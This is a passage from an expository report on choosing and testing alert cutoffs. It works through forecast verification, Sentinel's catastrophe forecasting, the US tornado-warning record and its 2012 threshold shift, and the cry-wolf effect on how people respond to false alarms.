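The team can calculate its verification rate from its alerts alone, but to calculate recall it also needs to count the events that came without an alert. If 43 events happened and alerts preceded 30 of them, recall is 70%, with a Wilson interval from 55% to 81%. The interval is wide because recall is based on only 43 events, even if the team made thousands of forecasts.

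Missing records distort recall more than chance does. If the team keeps only its alerts, it has 30 hits and no recorded misses, so its recall looks perfect. Keeping all 1,000 forecasts helps, but it still leaves out events that nobody thought to forecast. If there were 17 of those, the true total was 60 events and recall was 50%, while the verification rate stayed at 30%. The team can avoid this by writing down what counts as an event before the period starts, and by taking its list of events from a source that doesn't depend on its own questions.

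Finding out what happened in the silent cases can be expensive, so a team may check only a sample. The invented team has 900 silent cases, with about 13 events among them. If it checks 100 at random, it will find no events about one time in five. That result would still be consistent with an event rate of up to 3%, which would mean 27 misses and a recall of 53%. A better plan is to check all 100 forecasts of 5%, where 5 of the 13 misses should be, plus a sample of the 800 forecasts of 1%. Welinder, Welling and Perona (2012), in *Semisupervised Classifier Evaluation and Recalibration*, credit Bennett and Carvalho with the idea of dividing cases by score before sampling.

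Welinder and colleagues also used the scores of cases whose outcomes they had not looked up. They assumed that the scores of events follow one smooth curve and the scores of non-events another, fitted both curves to all the scores and a few known outcomes, and calculated recall and the verification rate from the fitted curves. For one detector of pedestrians in photographs, ten known outcomes gave an estimate close to the one from the full set of outcomes. With 20 known outcomes, the method had a smaller error than simple counting on almost all their datasets. On one set of handwritten digits, the scores didn't fit the assumed curves and the estimates were biased, though with 100 known outcomes they were still more accurate than simple counting. A forecasting team with only a few events would rely heavily on the assumed curves, because most of its misses lie in the thin upper tail of a very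 large number of low forecasts.

### What each pattern means

The total number of alerts that come true can hide a problem in one group of forecasts. The previous section gave two breakdowns of the same total, 26 of the team's 100 alerts, which is well within the range of chance. In the first, 5 of the 10 forecasts at 90% came true. Sound forecasts would do that badly about 0.2% of the time, so the team has strong evidence that its 90% forecasts are overconfident. In the second, 5 of the 60 forecasts at 15% came true. That rate is below the 10% cutoff, but sound forecasts would produce 5 or fewer about one time in ten, and the interval for the true rate runs from 4% to 18%, so the team would be wrong to change its cutoff on that evidence.

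The comparison therefore has to go group by group, including the group just below the cutoff.

| Finding | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Every group of alerts comes true less often than forecast | Forecasts too high | Recalibrate and keep the 10% cutoff |
| Verification rate falls, but each group comes true as often as forecast | A different mix of cases | None |
| The lowest group of alerts comes true less than 10% of the time | Forecasts near the cutoff too high | Recalibrate, or raise the cutoff on uncorrected forecasts |
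| Forecasts just below the cutoff come true more than 10% of the time | Forecasts near the cutoff too low | Recalibrate, or lower the cutoff on uncorrected forecasts |
| Alerts come true as forecast, but recall is lower than expected | Misses among the low forecasts, or events nobody forecast | Recalibrate the low forecasts, or widen the list of questions |

In the first case, suppose that events forecast at 15%, 40% and 90% actually happen 11%, 30% and 68% of the time. About 23 alerts in 100 will come true instead of 30. The costs have not changed and even the lowest group is still above 10%, so raising the cutoff to get back to 30 would add misses that cost more than the false alarms it avoids. Recalibrating the forecasts lowers the expected verification rate to about 23%, and all 100 alerts still go out.

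The mix of forecast probabilities can change without any fault in the forecasts. If the next 1,000 forecasts include 120 at 15%, 20 at 40% and 2 at 90%, the team will send 142 alerts and should expect about 28 of them, or 20%, to come true. Compared with last year's 30%, that could look like a failure. The team should instead compare each period's hits with the sum of the probabilities for that period's alerts.

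Teams most easily neglect the forecasts just below the cutoff, because nobody complains about an alert that never went out. If 18 of the 100 forecasts of 5% come true, the interval for their true rate runs from 12% to 27%, which is entirely above the cutoff. Alerting on them would have prevented 18 misses, which are as bad as 162 false alarms, and caused 82 false alarms. Recalibrating these forecasts to 18% and lowering the cutoff to 5% lead to the same alerts today, but recalibrating is usually better because a lowered cutoff becomes wrong as soon as somebody corrects the forecasts.

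The lowest group of alerts matters most for the cutoff, but evidence about it accumulates slowly. Distinguishing a true rate of 15% from one of 10%, using the same test as before, takes about 360 alerts in that group. The team gets 60 such alerts per 1,000 forecasts, so it would need 6,000 forecasts.

### Setting the cutoff on one period and judging it on another

A team that adjusts its cutoff to fit past outcomes, and then reports how well the new cutoff would have done on those same outcomes, will overstate its performance. Suppose the team has only 12 alerts at 15% on record and the forecasts are sound, so these alerts are worth sending. They will still appear to lose money if none or only one comes true, which happens 44% of the time. The team would then raise its cutoff and appear to have saved money on the old records, but it would lose money on new cases.

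Singh (2026), in *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences*, forecast when a statistical test would begin to flag a stock price as accelerating too fast for a random walk. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas publishes house-price indicators based on the same family of tests. Using 350 US stocks from 2004 to 2011, Singh trained each model on one period, chose its cutoff on a later period (the validation data), and then measured the results on a still later one (the test data) without changing the cutoff. Gaps of 140 trading days between the periods kept overlapping price histories from leaking information.

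Singh set the cutoff from an alert budget, meaning the number of false alerts that a user will put up with, and not from a cost ratio. The budgets were 0.5, 1 and 2 false alerts per stock per year. Alerts for the same stock within five days counted as one. For forecasts ten trading days ahead, two versions of the same tree-based model gave these results on the test data:

| Training data | Budget | Actual false alerts | Recall | Median warning (trading days) |
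|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced 2.5% sample | 0.5 | 0.61 | 11.5% | 5.4 |
| Balanced 2.5% sample | 1 | 1.03 | 24.1% | 5.9 |
| Balanced 2.5% sample | 2 | 1.64 | 42.5% | 6.5 |
| All data | 0.5 | 1.16 | 15.3% | 7.5 |
| All data | 1 | 1.51 | 25.1% | 6.2 |
| All data | 2 | 1.84 | 40.5% | 6.7 |

The model trained on all the data exceeded its smallest budget by more than a factor of two because its scores were distributed differently in the test period than in the validation period. If Singh had chosen the cutoffs on the test data, every row would have matched its budget and nobody would have seen the problem.

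The results allow a rough estimate of whether the alerts are worth reading, which the budget alone doesn't show. About 0.7% of the stock-days were followed by the start of a flagged episode within ten days, which implies about 0.18 episodes per stock per year. At a budget of 1, the balanced model therefore caught about 0.04 episodes per stock per year and sent 1.03 false alerts, so about one alert in 25 came true. Raising the budget from 1 to 2 added 18 or 19 false alerts for each extra episode caught, which is worthwhile only for a user who considers a missed episode at least 18 or 19 times as bad as a false alarm.

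Singh acknowledges that even this design has weak points. The 2.5% sample was one of 54 configurations in the study, and there is no independent record of why Singh picked it for the alert tests, so those results may look somewhat better than they should. There were also only five test periods, and in one of them, the second half of 2010, the ten-day ranking from the model that learned from all the data reversed. A stock about to be flagged outscored one that was not only 14% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. A check for unusual input data gave no warning, since the inputs looked more normal than in another period that went well. But the link between price volatility and the outcome had reversed. Singh proposes testing for such reversals on the validation data before issuing any scores. That rule came from studying the period that failed, so it still needs testing on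 a new period.

### Sentinel and events too rare to count

Sentinel is a small group of forecasters who watch for signs of global catastrophe. Language models sort millions of news items a week, the forecasters put probabilities on the important ones, and Sentinel publishes a weekly newsletter of events that "could be predictive of large-scale catastrophes". Its funding memo, *Sentinel* (rai and NunoSempere, 2025), includes a calibration chart and a Brier score of 0.1777. In the memo, the group also asks for $130,000 to build an alert system and run it for a year. The system would send warnings by text message, phone call, email and other channels.

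The Brier score is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event and 0 for no event. A perfect score is 0, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. Rai and NunoSempere point out that they don't know what to compare their score with, because they don't select questions for difficulty. The invented team would average about 0.03 on its 1,000 forecasts, mainly because most of its cases are easy. Sentinel's 0.1777 would show real skill if half the events on a list happened, but if only 23% did, someone who answered 23% every time would score about the same, 0.177.

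A Brier score doesn't test a cutoff either. Forecasting 5% when the true probability is 15% adds 0.01 to the expected score, and so does forecasting 50% when the true probability is 60%. With a cutoff of 10%, only the first error affects the alerts, because it suppresses one that should have been sent. To judge an alert system, a reader would need the low end of the calibration chart, with the number of forecasts behind each point.

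The memo gives no probability at which the planned system would send an alert. An earlier version of Sentinel's main page said that the forecasters would alert an emergency response team, and then the public, "when they deem the risk high enough". The newsletter has a colour code, but Sentinel described the codes as "a bit undefined" in a reply to a reader. The code was green in the fourth brief of 2026, Sentinel's *Trump walks back Greenland threats, US sends warships to the Middle East* (2026), which included the question of whether the US would strike Iran before April. By 20 April, with the two countries in open conflict, the code was yellow. Without a clear definition of yellow, nobody can judge whether the earlier green was a miss.

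A stated cutoff would determine which forecasts in the 20 April brief of *Sentinel Global Risks Watch* (Sempere, 2026) count as alerts. The forecasters gave a 14% chance that a cyberattack would cause more than $15 billion in damage within a year, with individual estimates from 5% to 25%. That is an alert at a cutoff of 10%. They gave a 1.6% chance to a cyberattack followed by a fall of at least 27% in the US stock market within ten trading days. Alerting on that forecast would imply that a miss is about 60 times as bad as a false alarm. This may well be right, but that judgment needs to be stated. The method of combining forecasts can also determine whether there is an alert. Sentinel reports the geometric mean, which leans towards the lower estimates. For two forecasters at 5% and 25%, the geometric mean is 11% and the ordinary average is 15%, so a cutoff of 12% would produce an alert only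 if the team used the ordinary average.

As in the river town, the right cutoff depends on how much loss an alert can prevent. Sentinel's own capacity to respond is limited. Rai and NunoSempere said the group put less effort into emergency response in 2025 for lack of money, and in July 2026 Sentinel called its response team "somewhat inactive".

If Sentinel adopted a cutoff for catastrophes themselves, there would be too few catastrophes to test it. Samotsvety (2024), the forecasting group that supplied Sentinel's first forecasters, set the threshold for a catastrophe at more than a million direct deaths in one year. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), expert estimates of the risk of a catastrophe linked to AI rise from 0.3% by 2030 to 2% by 2050. Whether the 2050 figure is right or ten times too high, the most likely result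 is that no such catastrophe happens by then.

A group that sends one independent alert a year, each with a stated probability of 10%, would need 29 false alarms in a row before it could reject that probability at the usual 5% significance level. At a stated probability of 1%, it would need 299. Also, if an alert prompted a response that prevented the disaster, the alert would be recorded as a false alarm.

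That leaves precursors, the smaller events that might lead to a catastrophe, such as an outbreak reaching a new continent or a shipping strait closing. They happen more often and have clear deadlines. The April brief asked whether ships would move freely through the Strait of Hormuz for more than a month by 3 November 2026, and whether the US and Iran would still be fighting on that date. A team can add up the forecast probabilities for such questions and compare the sum with the number that came true, even if the questions have different cutoffs. But it can't treat the forecasts as independent, because both of those questions depended on the same war, and the two cyberattack questions shared a threat and a deadline.

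The precursors closest to a catastrophe are themselves rare. The forecasters cited Mydoom, Klez and Sobig as examples of attacks that had passed the $15 billion mark, all from the early 2000s, so testing a cutoff on that question alone could take decades. Questions that settle every month are usually further from the disaster, and good calibration on elections or ceasefires may not carry over to pandemics.

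Precursors also test only part of the forecast. If a team gives a precursor a 20% chance and thinks it would lead to catastrophe 5% of the time, the chance of a catastrophe by that route is 1%. The outcomes of a hundred such precursor forecasts can show that the 20% is sound, but not whether the 5% should have been 0.5%, which would make the chance of catastrophe 0.1%, far below a cutoff of 1%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes a 2022 tournament that asked 169 experts and experienced forecasters about both near and distant risks, partly to see whether accuracy on short-term questions goes with particular views of long-term danger. Such a link would help a team choose whose 5% to believe, but the 5% would still be a judgement.

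## Tornado warnings in the United States

Forecasters at the US National Weather Service issue tornado warnings without stating a probability, so researchers have to estimate their cutoff from the agency's records. These go back to 1986 and show how many tornadoes came with a warning and how many warnings were false alarms. Forecasters across the country appear to have raised their cutoff in 2012, accepting more missed tornadoes in exchange for fewer false alarms.

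The National Weather Service issues two main kinds of tornado alert. Its Storm Prediction Center in Oklahoma issues a tornado watch for a group of counties when tornadoes are possible over the next several hours. One of 122 local forecast offices issues a tornado warning when a tornado seems imminent or is already on the ground. The country had about 1,400 tornadoes a year from 2008 to 2022, according to *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service* (Bewley, Brinson and colleagues, 2025), written for the Commerce Department's inspector general. About 1,170 of the 1,400 were rated EF0 or EF1, the two weakest of six damage classes, and only 44 were EF3 or stronger.

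### How a forecaster decides

A forecaster deciding whether to issue a tornado warning looks mainly for rotation. Doppler radar measures how fast the wind is moving towards or away from it, and strong winds blowing side by side in opposite directions suggest that the storm is rotating. The forecaster also considers the surrounding air, reports from spotters and storm chasers, and whether a watch is in effect, often under severe time pressure.

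*Possible Influences on National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, by Holiday, Baldwin and colleagues, reviews research that found forecasters differ in how much evidence they want before they warn. The closest thing to a common rule is a recommendation to warn when rotation near the ground reaches 30 knots and an index of the air's potential for strong tornadoes is at least zero. Holiday and colleagues cite a test on storms from 2016 to 2018 in which this rule would have caught 68% of tornadoes with a false alarm ratio of 63%, both better than the forecasters' own figures.

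A newer tool called TORP uses a machine-learning model to calculate the probability of a tornado from radar data. Holiday and colleagues applied it to 1,722 warnings from 2018, before forecasters had the tool. A cutoff of 20% would have kept nearly all the warnings that came true. A cutoff of 30% would have kept about 80% of the warnings that came true, and about 40% of all the warnings it kept would have come true. A cutoff of 40% would have kept about 60% of the warnings that came true, and a slightly higher share of the warnings it kept would have come true. The sample includes only storms that forecasters warned about, so these figures don't show how many missed tornadoes TORP would have caught.

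Holiday and colleagues recommend a cutoff of 30% to 40%. They compared cutoffs mainly by the critical success index, which divides the hits by the sum of hits, misses and false alarms. This index always ranks cutoffs in the same order as the F1 score, so it shares the fault of implying a cost ratio that no one chose. If TORP's probabilities are calibrated, a cutoff of 30% to 40% implies that a miss is only 1.5 to 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm. This seems inconsistent with their observation that forecasters, who issue about two warnings per tornado, evidently consider misses serious.

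### How the agency scores its warnings

The Weather Service reports its performance every year against three official goals.

| Measure | How the agency calculates it | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Average share of each tornado's time on the ground that a warning covered | at least 72% |
| False alarm ratio | Share of warnings with no tornado | at most 71% |
| Lead time | Average time from the warning to each minute of the tornado, counting minutes without a warning as zero | at least 13 minutes |

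The second goal means that at least 29% of warnings should verify.

The agency has used these formulas since October 2007, when it stopped warning whole counties and began drawing a warning area around each storm's likely path. The formulas give partial credit for late warnings. Bewley and colleagues describe a tornado near Dallas in December 2022 that stayed on the ground for 16 minutes. The warning came 7 minutes after it touched down. The agency scores a tornado at one-minute intervals, which gives 17 points here, and the warning covered the last 10. The tornado counts as 59% detected, with a lead time of 2.65 minutes, although people at the start of its path had no warning.

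Before October 2007, the official measure counted a tornado as detected even if the warning came while it was already on the ground. Brooks and Correia (2018) point out in *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* that an agency could have had a perfect score by warning of every tornado only after touchdown. They compare warnings from 1986 to 2016 using a stricter definition, which counts only tornadoes with a warning before touchdown. The detection figures below use this definition unless stated otherwise.

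The official lead time has a similar problem, because it combines how early warnings come with what share of tornadoes get one. Tornadoes with an advance warning had an average lead time of 18.8 minutes from 1986 to 2011, with no clear trend. The official average counts tornadoes without an advance warning as zero, and it rose from about 5 minutes in 1986 to about 13 in 2011 purely because forecasters warned about a larger share of tornadoes in advance.

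The goals also do not depend on a tornado's strength, as Sherburn, Nagele and Treadway (2024) point out in *Warning Performance Analytics through the Lens of a Tornado's Lifecycle*. Missing a brief tornado in an empty field lowers the detection score at least as much as missing one that destroys a town.

### Skill and cutoff as two bell curves

If the number of missed tornadoes changes, forecasters may have become better or worse at recognising dangerous storms, or they may now require more or less evidence before warning. Signal detection theory separates these two explanations.

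Suppose every threatening storm has a score for the strength of the evidence that it will produce a tornado. The scores of storms that produce no tornado form a bell curve, and the scores of storms that do produce one form another of the same width, further to the right. The curves overlap because some harmless storms look dangerous and some tornadoes come from storms that look harmless. The forecaster's skill, written D′, is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. The cutoff is a vertical line, and the forecaster warns about every storm to the right of it.

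Better radar or training moves the curves apart, which can reduce both misses and false alarms. Moving the line to the right reduces false alarms but increases misses, and it leaves skill unchanged.

To draw the curves, a researcher needs to know how many storms forecasters considered and rightly left without a warning, a number that nobody records. Brooks and Correia assumed, as Brooks had in a 2004 analysis, that tornadoes make up a tenth of the cases that forecasters seriously consider. They call the figure arbitrary, but a share as low as 5% or as high as 20% is unlikely given the curves that Brooks fitted to several years of data.

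From 2008 to 2011, forecasters warned about roughly 65% of tornadoes in advance, and about 75% of their warnings were false alarms. If 100 of 1,000 cases had tornadoes, these rates would give 65 hits and 195 false alarms, so forecasters would have warned in 21.7% of the 900 cases without a tornado. If the strength of the evidence follows bell curves of equal width for cases with and without tornadoes, the warning cutoff is 0.78 standard deviations above the average for cases without a tornado and 0.39 below the average for cases with one. The two averages are therefore 1.17 standard deviations apart. Brooks and Correia give a range of 1 to 1.35 for this distance in those years.

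At that level of skill, no cutoff can meet the official goals for both detection and false alarms. A cutoff low enough to warn of 72% of tornadoes before touchdown gives a false alarm ratio of 78%. Raising the cutoff until that ratio falls to 71% reduces detection to about 55%. Meeting both goals would take a D′ of about 1.44. The real gap is somewhat smaller because the official detection measure also counts late warnings, but the agency still can't close it just by telling forecasters to issue warnings more or less readily.

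### What changed in 2012

In 1986 forecasters warned about 26% of tornadoes in advance. The share reached 72% in 2003 and was still 70% in 2011. Brooks and Correia attribute the gains of the early 1990s mostly to new Doppler radars, which made it easier to distinguish storms that would produce tornadoes from those that would not. In the late 1990s forecasters lowered their cutoff for issuing warnings, which raised detection a lot and false alarms a little. Their skill at distinguishing the storms improved again in the early 2000s.

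Detection then fell to 63% in 2012 and 47% in 2014, and it was 50% in 2016. The averages for the two periods are:

| Tornadoes | 2008–11 | 2012–16 |
|---|---|---|
| Warning before touchdown | 66% | 53% |
| Warning only while on the ground | 9% | 12% |
| No warning | 25% | 35% |

The false alarm ratio also fell, by roughly half as many percentage points as the detection rate. This fits a higher warning threshold with no change in forecasters' ability to distinguish tornadic from non-tornadic cases. With D′ still at 1.17, a threshold that catches 53% of tornadoes gives a false alarm ratio of 70%. In a regional analysis in *NWS Tornado Warnings*, Kennedy, Brooks and Correia (2019) also found significant falls in both measures from 2012.

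Brooks and Correia link the change to calls for fewer false alarms after the tornadoes of spring 2011, especially the one that killed more than 150 people in Joplin, Missouri. They also checked other explanations. The mix of weak and strong tornadoes barely changed between the two periods and accounts for less than a tenth of the fall in detection. The later period had fewer large outbreaks, and forecasters have fewer misses and fewer false alarms on outbreak days. The false alarm ratio should therefore have risen, but it fell. Nobody was pressing for fewer false alarms in severe thunderstorm warnings, and those performed much the same before and after 2012.

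Their explanation is the best available, but the default length of a tornado warning fell from 45 minutes to 30 at the same time, and warnings became about 4 minutes shorter on average than the earlier trend would have predicted. A shorter warning can end before the tornado arrives, turning a hit into a miss, so some of the fall in detection may be unrelated to the cutoff. But a shorter warning also has less time to come true, so the change should have raised the false alarm ratio unless forecasters renewed the warnings. The ratio fell instead, and a higher cutoff is still the more natural explanation for that.

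The assumed share of tornadoes is a weaker point. After Brooks published the 2004 analysis, a Weather Service meteorologist objected that it never defined which storms count as seriously considered. Forecasters first judge whether a storm deserves close attention, then whether to warn. If they had changed which cases they considered easy, the estimated warning threshold could move even though they required the same evidence as before. The objection also applies to the 2018 paper, which still assumes a constant share. But Brooks and Correia also plotted detection against the verification rate, which doesn't require counting the storms that forecasters correctly left without a warning. They found about the same critical success index after 2012 as in the years just before. This supports the view that quality did not change much, though it can't show exactly where forecasters set the threshold.

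### The cost ratio implied by the warnings

Brooks and Correia knew of no work estimating the costs of misses and false alarms in tornado warnings. Their figures imply a cost ratio, but they did not calculate it.

The calculation starts from the marginal verification rate, which here is the chance of a tornado for a storm exactly on the line. In the bell-curve model, the odds for such a storm are

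(share of tornadoes ÷ share of other cases) × (height of the tornado curve ÷ height of the other curve).

The ratio of the heights is e^(D′(t − D′/2)), where t is the distance from the line to the peak of the curve for storms without a tornado. For 2008 to 2011, D′ is 1.17 and t is 0.78, so the ratio is 1.26. Multiplying by 1/9 gives odds of 0.14, or a probability of 12%. Warnings right at the line therefore came true about 12% of the time, compared with 25% for all warnings. Forecasters who draw the line there are acting as if a miss is about 7 times as bad as a false alarm.

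For 2012 to 2016, the same skill with a detection rate of 53% puts the marginal rate at 17%, which implies a ratio of about 5 to 1. Repeating both calculations with the shares that Brooks considered too low and too high gives a range:

| Tornadoes as a share of cases considered | 2008–11: marginal rate | Cost ratio | 2012–16: marginal rate | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 9 to 1 | 15% | 5.5 to 1 |
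| 10% | 12% | 7 to 1 | 17% | 5 to 1 |
| 20% | 19% | 4 to 1 | 21% | 3.8 to 1 |

The ratio fell at every assumed share of tornadoes among the cases, but very little if that share is a fifth. The ratio also depends on what counts as a detection. If detections include tornadoes that got a warning only while they were on the ground, and the share stays at a tenth, the ratio is about 9 to 1 before 2012 and 6 to 1 afterwards.

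The effect of the change is easier to see in 1,000 cases with 100 tornadoes.

| | Hits | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–11 cutoff | 65 | 35 | 195 |
| 2012–16 cutoff | 53 | 47 | 123 |

The higher cutoff avoided 72 false alarms but added 12 misses, so it was worthwhile only if a miss is less than 6 times as bad as a false alarm. If a false alarm counts as 1 and a miss as 10, the weighted total rises from 545 to 593. If a miss counts as 4, the total falls from 335 to 311.

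These numbers are rough. Detection is measured per tornado and the false alarm ratio per warning. One warning can cover several tornadoes, so hits are counted slightly differently in the two measures. If shorter warnings caused part of the fall in detection, the cutoff moved less than assumed in the calculation, and the ratio for the later period should be closer to the earlier one. The single cutoff is also an average across forecasters, who use different cutoffs, as Holiday and colleagues note.

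Nobody has measured the true ratio of the harm from a missed warning to the harm from a false alarm, but some of its components are known. *Human Factors Affecting Tornado Warning Decisions in National Weather Service Forecast Offices* (Alsheimer, Johnstone and colleagues, 2018) notes that a tornado warning interrupts broadcasts and makes many people anxious. People also lose time and businesses lose trade, and a false alarm does more harm if it makes people less likely to act on the next warning. The harm from a missed warning includes only what a warning could have prevented. The Weather Service's parent agency, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), told Bewley and colleagues that most of the economic loss from tornadoes is damage to buildings, which no warning can prevent, and that fewer than 1.5% of tornadoes kill anyone.

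The average missed tornado is therefore much less harmful than the ones people remember, and an average ratio of 5 or 7 to 1 is not absurd. A single ratio for all tornadoes is still a poor guide. In the years after 2000, forecasters warned in advance about roughly 90% of EF3 tornadoes and 60% to 70% of the weakest ones. The share warned in advance also fell most steeply after 2011 among EF0 and EF1 tornadoes, so most of the extra misses were probably the least harmful kind. This is the best argument for the higher cutoff, though the records contain no estimate of how many people the extra misses hurt.

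The shorter lead times may not have done much harm either. For tornadoes warned in advance, the average lead time fell from 18.8 minutes to 15.6. Brooks and Correia cite work by Simmons and Sutter suggesting that extra lead time reduces deaths only up to about 15 minutes. If so, the greater harm was to people who got no warning before the tornado touched down.

In the 2018 data, Holiday and colleagues found that warnings were confirmed least often in sparsely populated areas, and they suggest that forecasters may worry less about false alarms where few people live. But a missed tornado there also harms fewer people, so the cost ratio, and therefore the cutoff, may be no different. Some of the apparent false alarms there may also have been real tornadoes that nobody saw.

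### Missed goals and the dispute of 2026

The pattern has continued since the period Brooks and Correia studied. Bewley and colleagues found that the Weather Service had met its false alarm goal in 9 of the previous 12 fiscal years but had consistently missed its detection and lead time goals since 2011. Raising the warning cutoff without improving forecasting skill would produce this result. Staff they interviewed acknowledged the decline, but Bewley and colleagues could not determine its cause and cited Brooks and Correia's explanation as one consistent with the data.

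The agency has met its 13-minute lead-time goal for tornadoes of EF3 and above since 2008, but the overall average does not show this because weaker tornadoes make up 97% of the total. Performance also varied widely between local offices, even those with similar numbers of tornadoes. The evaluators did not identify the reason but suggested that experience, training and staffing may play a part. Different cutoffs could also be responsible, and each office's detection and false alarm figures would help to show whether they are. An office with a higher cutoff should have fewer detections and fewer false alarms than its neighbours, while an office with less skill should have fewer detections without the reduction in false alarms.

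Neither goal measures the harm done by a missed tornado or a false alarm. The agency has no official measure of deaths or economic losses for judging its warnings, and it collects no data on how the public responds to them. Bewley and colleagues recommended measuring both deaths and economic losses. NOAA agreed only in part, objecting that there are too few deadly tornadoes for a stable measure, and offered to test a measure of deaths internally.

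The quality of tornado warnings became a political dispute in 2026. On 6 March, four tornadoes struck southwest Michigan, killing four people and injuring more than 20. The National Weather Service issued a series of tornado warnings that day (Michigan Public, *Michigan officials have questions on National Weather Service tornado warning system*, 2026), but it had issued no tornado watch, and the state's two senators demanded an explanation (Office of Sen. Elissa Slotkin, *Slotkin, Peters Press National Weather Service for Answers*, 2026). They also asked whether a lack of staff had contributed (WDET, *National Weather Service says Detroit area office has what it needs*, 2026).

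The lack of a watch may make later warnings less accurate. In data from 1997 to 2007, *Evaluation of NWS Watch and Warning Performance* found that tornado warnings did worst when no watch was in effect. Under a tornado watch, detection was much higher and false alarms were slightly lower. A watch may make local forecasters more alert, but it is also more likely on days when tornadoes are easier to foresee, so the comparison can't show how much a watch in Michigan would have helped.

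In April, five tornadoes touched down near Kansas City after the local Weather Service office's afternoon forecast had given no chance of tornadoes. Dineen (2026) writes in *Why the US may be unprepared for a deadly storm season* that delayed or missed weather balloon launches that morning may have contributed, and that staff cuts may explain the missed launches. NOAA lost more than 1,000 staff in 2025 and has since tried to rehire hundreds. A Weather Service spokesperson said that NOAA's weather model performance "shows no evidence of degradation".

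Losing balloon data would reduce forecasters' skill, which moves the bell curves closer together. If skill is falling nationally, the detection rate should fall without the drop in false alarms that accompanied its decline after 2011. One or two surprise outbreaks can't show whether skill has fallen, because forecasters miss some tornadoes even when their skill is unchanged.

The meteorologist Alan Gerard, who spent much of his career at NOAA, argues that the trouble began long before the staff cuts. In October, Gerard (2026) cited the inspector general's evaluation in *Southwest severe weather outbreak raises concerns about NWS warnings* and blamed the agency for no longer treating warnings as its top priority once it considered the problem solved. One of his examples was a storm near San Mateo, New Mexico, that had no warning in effect even though radar showed a clear signature of tornado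 debris. Debris in the air means that a tornado is very probably already on the ground, so the probability was far above any cutoff from 10% to 20%, and caution about false alarms can't explain that kind of miss.

Gerard wants specialists to issue tornado warnings in place of generalists spread over 122 offices. The main purpose would be to raise skill, but the change could also reduce differences between forecasters' personal cutoffs. The specialists would still have to decide how many false alarms to accept to avoid one missed tornado.

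## Whether people stop responding after false alarms

Many weather professionals want fewer false tornado warnings because they fear that people will stop acting on warnings. This is called the cry-wolf effect, and it is the main objection to low cutoffs in any field. As in the river town, lost trust makes each false alarm more harmful and so raises the right cutoff.

### The fable as a cost-loss problem

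Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, assign dollar values to Aesop's fable. When the shepherd boy calls, six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10, so the cost of responding, C, is $60. A wolf would kill about three sheep worth $200 each, so the loss from a missed warning, L, is $600. C/L is 0.1, so the boy should call whenever he sees at least a 10% chance of a wolf. Up to 90% of his calls could be false even if his probabilities were sound. The villagers stopped responding after two false calls and ignored the third, when the wolf came, so they would not tolerate a false alarm ratio of 67%.

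By cost-loss reasoning the villagers made the mistake. The boy can't change them, but he can choose the cutoff that serves such villagers best. In Roulston and Smith's model, a fraction q of people act on an alert, so an alert at probability p costs qC + (1 − q)pL on average. If q is fixed, the best cutoff is still C/L. They let q depend on the cutoff w:

q = w^λ.

A higher exponent λ means people tolerate false alarms less. At λ = 0, everyone always acts. At λ = 1, the share of people who act equals the cutoff, so 10% act on alerts with a 10% cutoff and 60% act on alerts with a 60% cutoff.

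Alerts save q(w) × G(w) compared with never alerting, where G(w) is what they would save if everyone acted. Raising the cutoff above C/L increases q and reduces G. The best cutoff is the point where a small further increase would raise q by the same percentage that it lowers G. At C/L, a small increase barely reduces G, because the alerts it removes would save, on average, about as much as they cost. Any cry-wolf effect, however weak, therefore justifies a cutoff at least slightly above C/L.

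In the simplest case, every forecast probability from 0 to 100% is equally common and λ is 1. Writing c for C/L, the best cutoff is

w = (2c + √(4c² − 6c + 3)) / 3,

which is 59% when c is 0.1. Moving from 10% to 59% lowers the false alarm ratio from 45% to 21% and the average cost by 28%.

But in that case the event happens half the time, and few warning systems deal with events that common. Roulston and Smith therefore repeated the analysis with forecasts in which high probabilities are rare. The table applies their formulas with c = 0.1 to both cases, using a base rate of 10% for the rarer event.

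| λ | Response at a 10% cutoff | Best cutoff, base rate 50% | Cost saved by raising the cutoff | Best cutoff, base rate 10% | Cost saved by raising the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10% | 0 | 10% | 0 |
| 0.2 | 63% | 33% | 20% | 12% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 10% | 59% | 28% | 20% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 78% | 16% | 40% | 0.4% |

For the rarer event, villagers who ignore most alerts still ignore them at the best cutoff, because forecasts confident enough to persuade them hardly ever occur. The savings are largest when protection is very cheap, the event is common and people are only moderately intolerant of false alarms. At a C/L of 0.01 and a λ of about 0.2, Roulston and Smith found that raising the cutoff from 1% to about 30% cut the average cost by more than half. At a C/L of 0.5, they found little to gain at any λ.

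At the time, the UK Met Office issued early warnings of severe weather at a probability of 60%. Roulston and Smith suggest that imperfect response might justify such a high cutoff, but in their fuller analysis, 60% is the best cutoff for rare events only if λ is above 1 and perhaps above 3. Even then, raising the cutoff to 60% saves less than 5%.

They had no data on λ and call the link between the cutoff and how people respond "poorly understood". At λ = 1, nine people in ten would ignore alerts issued at a 10% cutoff, so the actual size of the effect matters a lot.

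### What happens in tornado country

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compares the casualties of US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false alarm ratios, controlling for factors including the tornado's strength and the length of advance warning. A false alarm ratio one standard deviation higher was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. Casualties are a better measure than questionnaire answers, but nobody observed whether the victims had ignored a warning. Places where tornadoes are hard to see on radar may have both more false alarms and more deaths, for reasons unrelated to trust.

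Simmons and Sutter also estimated how much casualties fall with longer lead times, and found that this effect was about the same size as the effect of false alarms. They concluded that the Weather Service could not reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to improve detection, or by accepting less detection to reduce false alarms.

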